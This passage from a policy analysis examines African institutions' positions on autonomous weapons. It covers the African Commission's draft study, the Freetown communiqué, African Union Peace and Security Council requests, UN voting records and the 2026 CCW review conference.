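The ACHPR study's chapter on the right to life draws often on Chengeta's earlier publications. Seven of its 29 footnotes cite him, referring to five works, on dignity, accountability, the law of war, human control and race. Three other footnotes from the introduction through the chapter on freedom of expression also cite him. When the drafters first question whether autonomous weapons can meet the requirements of distinction, necessity and proportionality, they cite only his article, but they add three other authors when they return to the point.

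The drafters also write that "stakeholders" have warned of arbitrary killings by autonomous weapons. The footnote cites a UN expert's report on racism, an academic article and Chengeta.

The study is not independent support for Chengeta's views. An expert may properly cite his own work, and the chapter also uses many other sources, including Heyns's UN report. If the Commission adopts the study, the adoption will be significant because an African institution will have accepted his arguments.

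### Bias and the duty to eliminate discrimination

The drafters object to the phrase "mitigation of bias", which has become common in AI strategies. Human rights treaties require states to prohibit and eliminate discrimination, and the drafters regard mitigation as a weaker standard. This objection comes from a 2023 paper by Chengeta on race and autonomous weapons. The drafters are also sceptical of "algorithmic fairness", because it relies on statistical measures while discrimination depends on context.

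Suppose a weapon with facial recognition wrongly identifies black people as targets three times as often as white people, and engineers reduce the ratio to one and a half. They have mitigated the bias, but black people still face a greater risk of being killed by mistake. It is hard to see why anyone should accept the remaining difference in a weapon.

The objection is less convincing as a general rule for AI. States have a duty to eliminate discrimination, and as a step towards that they can order engineers to mitigate it in particular systems. The Commission's own language has also been inconsistent. The preamble to Resolution 473 quotes a UN report on the need to "mitigate" the effect of racially biased beliefs on algorithms, and the study's list of aims includes "mitigating, if not, resolving" the harms of new technologies. The objection is reasonable when a strategy promises only mitigation,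 because a government could then meet its target while the discrimination continued.

### What the study wants institutions to do

The drafters intend their recommendations to guide the Commission's thinking and any tools it creates. Their survey of African institutions suggests how they would divide the work. The Commission's working group on the death penalty and extrajudicial killings would address threats to life, and might use AI to document killings and disappearances. The Peace and Security Council could address the security risks of misuse, while ECOWAS and other regional bodies could bring national rules closer together.

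This division of labour is sensible, but it sets no legal limit on any weapon and depends on institutions that the Commission does not control. A binding African rule on military AI would more likely come from the Peace and Security Council, whose decisions member states have agreed to carry out.

### The right to peace and the 2025 submission

Article 23 of the African Charter gives all peoples a right to national and international peace and security. According to the study, no other regional human rights instrument has such a provision. The study's drafters fear that autonomous weapons could escalate a conflict by accident and make it "alarmingly easy to resort to war". The study also cites a submission on autonomous weapons that the Commission sent to the UN Secretary-General in May 2024.

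Dersso's 2025 submission answered another request from the Secretary-General, this time on military AI as a whole. Dersso argues that peace is a right of peoples as well as a matter between governments, so a state must refrain from attacking its neighbours and also make sure that military AI doesn't feed conflicts, deepen inequality or violate people's dignity.

Dersso asks states to respect the prohibition on the use of force and the law of war, to be open about how they develop and transfer military AI, and to compensate victims. Dersso also asks them to share technical knowledge, because governments can't regulate technology they don't understand. Dersso gives two recent examples: the jamming of satellite navigation in eastern Congo, which affected flights, and the possession of armed drones by an Islamic State group in West Africa.

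The submission is milder than the study. It names autonomous weapons only in summarizing the African Union's AI strategy, and it briefly mentions human control near the end. Dersso calls for a "robust and effective legal regime", which could but need not mean a treaty, and does not ask for a ban.

Chengeta and Manyatera propose that a danger to peace should count against a weapon, and Article 23 could give that proposal a basis in a treaty. Dersso uses the article more conventionally, mainly to support the existing prohibition on the use of force, which applies regardless of the weapon. The Charter also binds only African states, and most developers of military AI are elsewhere.

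The submission's most original argument concerns mining. Military AI depends on cobalt, lithium and rare earth elements, which Africa has in abundance. Under Article 21 of the Charter, peoples may freely dispose of their natural resources, and states must eliminate foreign economic exploitation. Dersso cites a 2024 report by the Commission's working group on extractive industries, which found that mining can fuel conflicts and that the resulting insecurity makes exploitative mining easier. On this view, military AI can contribute to violence in Africa before anyone uses it there. The submission therefore asks for strict oversight of the supply chain and a fair share of the benefits.

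African governments could act on this without waiting for agreement in Geneva, because they decide who may mine on their territory and on what terms. But doing so would help mining communities more than it would help control weapons, because the same cobalt and lithium go into phones and cars, and a mining ministry can't tell which shipment will end up in a drone.

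## The Freetown Communiqué and the African Union's unfinished common position

West African governments have treated autonomous weapons mainly as a problem of security and the arms trade. On 17 and 18 April 2024, representatives of ECOWAS states met in Freetown, Sierra Leone, and issued a communiqué in favour of a treaty. Two months later, the African Union's Peace and Security Council asked for a common position on AI, but it appears not to have received one yet.

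### The case made at Freetown

Sierra Leone's president, Julius Maada Bio, opened the conference by calling for an international legal instrument and urging ECOWAS states to take the lead. The audience included government officials, heads of regional institutions and civil society groups, according to *Sierra Leone Regional Conference*, an account by Article 36, a British advocacy group that took part. Latin American, Caribbean and Southeast Asian countries had already held similar conferences.

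The representatives gave their reasons in the communiqué, ECOWAS's *Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspect of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024). They said weak international arms regulation had worsened the region's wars, terrorism and internal unrest. They expected autonomous weapons to become easy to copy and trade, and so to reach criminal networks and terrorists. They feared that a lack of specific rules would lead to an arms race and damage the region's efforts to build peace through economic and political integration.

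A treaty binds governments, not insurgents, and rules on the arms trade won't stop an armed group that can build an autonomous weapon from a commercial drone and free software. But armed groups also take weapons from armies. The Institute for Security Studies' *Peace & Security Council Report* (2026) describes how Islamic State West Africa Province, a faction of Boko Haram, captured military equipment around Lake Chad and then made greater use of drones in 2025. A treaty that kept the most dangerous autonomous weapons out of national arsenals would leave fewer of them for armed groups to capture. To do that, it would have to ban possession as well as use, a point the communiqué does not address.

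### What the representatives committed to

They made four commitments:

- to support the urgent negotiation of a legally binding instrument "with specific prohibitions and regulations"
- to strengthen regional cooperation and advance common positions that help to bring about such an instrument
- to promote dialogue with international organisations, civil society and academia
- to endorse work towards a common regional position and carry it out together.

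Only the first concerns the content of the law. It follows the two-tier model of bans and regulations that Richard Moyes, Article 36's managing director, discussed at the conference. The representatives did not specify which weapons should be banned. They noted the UN Secretary-General's call to ban weapons that work without human control and cannot comply with the law of war, but in diplomatic language governments can note a proposal without adopting it.

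The communiqué also leaves open where talks should take place. It does not take up Article 36's argument for the General Assembly, so a government could honour the communiqué in full while insisting that all talks stay in the CCW.

The fourth commitment is unclear about whether a common regional position already exists. The representatives endorsed a process of working towards "the emergence of a common regional position", which suggests that it does not, but added "as articulated in the communiqué", which suggests that it does. The more cautious reading, that the position does not yet exist, is better because representatives at a conference issued the text, not the heads of state or ministers who govern ECOWAS, and they did not list the countries present. The communiqué is therefore a strong political signal from West Africa, but calling it the ECOWAS position overstates its status.

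The representatives' account of Resolution 473 is also a little generous. They credited the African Commission with drawing attention to "the need for meaningful human control over autonomy in weapons systems", but the Commission's appeal was about new technologies in general. General Comment No. 3 would have been a better citation. The representatives did not claim that the Commission had asked for a treaty, although a hasty reader might think so, because the next paragraph attributes such a call to the African Group's 2021 statement.

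### Chengeta and the African Union at Freetown

Neither the communiqué nor Article 36's account mentions Chengeta attending the conference. This is only weak evidence that he was absent, since the communiqué names no participants and Article 36 names only Bio and Moyes. As the campaign's Africa lead, he would have been an obvious person to invite.

The communiqué's wording does not suggest that Chengeta helped draft it either. It contains nothing on ubuntu or colonial rule, and it mentions dignity only when recalling Resolution 473. Campaigners also use its more distinctive phrases, such as "digital dehumanization". The representatives asked for a treaty in line with human rights law as well as the law of war, as Chengeta would have wished, but many others ask for the same thing.

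The African Union's part is better documented. Sarjoh Bah, one of its officials, spoke on behalf of the commissioner for political affairs, peace and security. In the African Union's text of the speech, Bah proposes that ECOWAS include autonomous weapons in its convention, presumably the 2006 treaty on small arms, and that Africa develop a "comprehensive continental position" on the weapons. Bah also proposes that Sierra Leone, which then sat on both the Peace and Security Council and the UN Security Council, use those seats to promote regional, continental and global rules.

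The first proposal was the boldest, because an amended convention could bind West African states without any agreement in Geneva. But governments would have had to ratify the amendment, and a treaty written for rifles and grenades is poorly suited to rules on software that selects targets. The representatives left the idea out of their communiqué. The Peace and Security Council asked for something similar to the proposed continental position that June, but it asked for positions on AI, and there is no evidence that it was responding to Bah.

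### Two requests from the Peace and Security Council

The African Union Peace and Security Council held its 1214th meeting, its first on AI, on 13 June 2024. In its *Communiqué* (2024), the Council requested two Common African Positions, one on the rules of international humanitarian law (the law of war) that govern AI in armed conflict, and the other on AI's impact on peace, security, democracy and development. It also asked for a study, an advisory group that would report every six months, and frameworks to oversee the use of AI in military operations.

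The position on humanitarian law matters more for autonomous weapons, because its drafters could hardly avoid the question of what a commander may leave to a machine. On 29 January 2024 the Council had adopted a Common African Position on how international law applies in cyberspace. It probably had that success in mind when it gave the task to the African Union's special rapporteur on international law and cyberspace.

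That precedent shows that African governments can agree on a text about a new technology, but it is only modestly encouraging because that position concerned how existing law applies. A useful position on autonomous weapons would have to settle whether existing law is enough, and governments in Geneva disagree on that question.

The Council returned to the subject at its 1267th meeting, on 20 March 2025. It again asked for a common position and also called for an African charter on AI, according to Rahel Hassen of the Institute for Security Studies, a South African research institute, in *Africa Cannot Afford to Delay Regulating Autonomous Weapons* (allAfrica, 2026). The AI charter could be a treaty, like the African Charter, or only a declaration.

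On 16 April 2026 the African Union Peace and Security Council held its 1339th meeting, at ministerial level and with Ethiopia in the chair. In its *Communiqué* (2026), the Council asked the African Union's staff to "expedite the finalization" of the study and of the position on peace, security, democracy and development. It no longer mentioned its request for a position on humanitarian law, the one most closely related to weapons. The special rapporteur may still be working on that position, or officials may have merged the two positions.

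The ministers advocated AI rules aligned with humanitarian law and with "principles of meaningful human control". They also worried about "the potential weaponization of AI", but did not name autonomous weapons. Most of the communiqué's twenty paragraphs are about development, including AI in African languages, computing power and a fund for start-ups. The ministers' call for future rules also gives member states nothing to carry out.

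The Institute for Security Studies lists Sierra Leone, Nigeria and South Africa as members of the Council in May 2026, so a lack of interested members is unlikely to explain the omission. It is unclear whether any of the three asked for stronger wording.

Solomon Dersso had been the African Commission's focal point for its AI study. In *From Optimism to AI Realism*, Dersso and Habu (2026) welcomed the April meeting as more sober than the first, but wanted the Council to pay more attention to autonomous weapons and algorithmic targeting. They also warned that different parts of the African Union were making separate AI policies. The Commission's draft study and the Council's unfinished study are an example.

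The Council does not appear to have adopted the common position since April. In an article dated 20 November 2026, Hassen mentions the request for one and calls for a common negotiating stance, but does not refer to an adopted text. A specialist writing during the Geneva conference would probably have cited the text if it existed.

The subject may explain some of the delay. The Institute for Security Studies finds that African unity is strongest on symbolic and governance issues, and weaker where the survival of governments, foreign alliances or material interests are at stake. Its best example of success is the Ezulwini Consensus of 2005, in which African states agreed on how to reform the UN Security Council. Almost any government can support the principle of human control, but a ban would affect what an army may buy to fight insurgents, and from which foreign partner. A common position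 that is vague about weapons would be the quickest to finish, but it would be of little use to African diplomats in Geneva.

### How African states voted

General Assembly votes are better evidence of what governments will support in their own names. The table covers the resolutions on autonomous weapons since 2023. Committee votes are preliminary, and the full Assembly votes later.

| Vote | For, against, abstaining | African states against or abstaining |
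|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | Mali and Niger against |
| General Assembly, 22 December 2023 | 152, 4, 11 | Mali against; Madagascar, Niger and South Sudan abstained |
| General Assembly, 2 December 2024 | 166, 3, 15 | None |
| General Assembly, 1 December 2025 | 164, 6, 7 | Burundi against |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163, 5, 9 | Burundi and the Republic of Congo abstained |

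Niger's position changed within weeks in 2023. The United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) lists Niger as voting against the draft, while the official record of the final vote, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), lists it as abstaining. Mali voted against both times. A year later both countries voted in favour, as the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) shows.

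Mali and Niger, like Russia, voted against the resolution. Their closeness to Russia in 2023 may explain their votes, but Burkina Faso was also close to Russia and voted in favour.

In January 2024 these three countries announced that they would leave ECOWAS, and they left a year later, so even a finished ECOWAS position would not cover them. They have formed their own Alliance of Sahel States, which one scholar quoted by the Institute for Security Studies regards as a possible obstacle to African Union diplomacy. However, they have not turned against rules on autonomous weapons. All three voted for the 2024 resolution after announcing that they would leave ECOWAS, and none voted against or abstained in 2025.

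African support rose from 39 votes in December 2023 to 51 a year later. Among the fifteen countries that then belonged to ECOWAS, it rose from eight to fourteen. The Freetown conference took place between the two votes, but it may not explain the increase, because most of the new African votes came from countries that had not voted at all in 2023. One of them was Sierra Leone, although Article 36 lists it as a co-sponsor of that year's resolution. The 2023 vote took place three days before Christmas, and some delegates may have been away.

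A vote in favour also meant less in those years than it does now. The 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and write a report. Human Rights Watch (2024) counted 42 co-sponsors besides Austria, which proposed it. The United States voted for both that resolution and the 2024 one without supporting a treaty.

The 2025 resolution called on CCW states to complete their draft "with a view to future negotiations", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), and the United States voted against it. In October 2026 the First Committee called on CCW states to negotiate. Most African states kept voting in favour as the resolutions became more demanding, which is better evidence of their views than the near-unanimous vote of 2024.

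Burundi is the clearest exception. In December 2025 it also voted against a resolution on military AI in general and another on AI in the command of nuclear weapons, so its objection was not specific to autonomous weapons. Hassen sees its 2026 abstention as progress.

Few African states have taken the lead on these texts. Sierra Leone was the only African country among the 21 original sponsors of the UN General Assembly's draft *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Egypt and Nigeria were also co-sponsors in 2026, according to allAfrica. Their support matters more than most because Bhila had named both among the African countries that might want such weapons.

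### Senegal and South Africa in autumn 2026

Senegal made one of the more detailed national statements that autumn. On 15 September, Ibrahima Cissé, an ambassador who advises the foreign ministry, spoke in Dakar at a forum organised with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). allAfrica's *Dakar réaffirme son 'plein soutien' à l'interdiction des armes létales* (2026) reports that he declared full support for binding rules against autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects and those designed to target human beings directly "without distinction" ("sans distinction").

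The ICRC also wants to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon, but its second category covers all those designed or used to apply force against people. Cissé's last two words may narrow that second category. Read literally, they would permit a weapon that attacks people as long as it can tell fighters from civilians. He may have been speaking loosely, but a negotiator would want to know which version Senegal supports.

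Cissé was clearer about human control, saying that people should constantly control the selection and attack of targets and be able to understand the system, supervise it and interrupt it if necessary. Governments can apply part of this standard without a treaty. Hassen suggests that buyers require suppliers to disclose a weapon's targeting functions and test results, and that buyers reassess the weapon whenever its software changes.

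The South African statement came from members of parliament. In October, their delegation to the Inter-Parliamentary Union, a world body of national parliaments, called for a binding instrument on the military use of AI. Parliament of South Africa's *South African (SA) Delegation Calls for Binding International Rules* quotes delegation member Doris Mpapane, who argued that all countries have a stake in the rules whatever their technological capacity. The delegation wanted safeguards to keep AI systems under meaningful human control, but it did not ask for a ban on autonomous weapons and cannot commit the government. Its statement therefore falls well short of the national ban that Chengeta urged on South Africa in 2018.

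### The Geneva conference of November 2026

African diplomats went into the CCW review conference with a clear position. In March 2026 the African Group had repeated its support for a legally binding instrument. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a count by the campaign's monitoring team, reports that the group called the chair's draft "a sufficient foundation for negotiations" at the expert group's last session, which ended on 4 September. By then 76 states wanted to negotiate from that draft, including 70 CCW parties, a majority of the treaty's parties.

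In that forum the Group speaks for the African parties to the treaty, which many African states have never joined. Its members were also less active in the detailed work. Automated Decision Research names no African state among those that spoke five times or more at the March session. None of the seven countries that formally proposed negotiations before the conference was African. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) lists them as Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama.

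On 21 November the conference agreed only to two more years of work on rules that may or may not be legally binding. ABC News reported that activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

African states therefore got less than they had asked for, since the Group wanted negotiations and a binding result. They still gained something over the 2023 mandate, in which CCW states told the experts to formulate only "a set of elements of an instrument". The experts must now work on the instrument itself.

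The consensus rule will also apply to that text, so Russia or the United States can block a binding version, and any African party can block a weak one. But blocking the text would leave the CCW with no instrument, which would suit the governments that want no rules.
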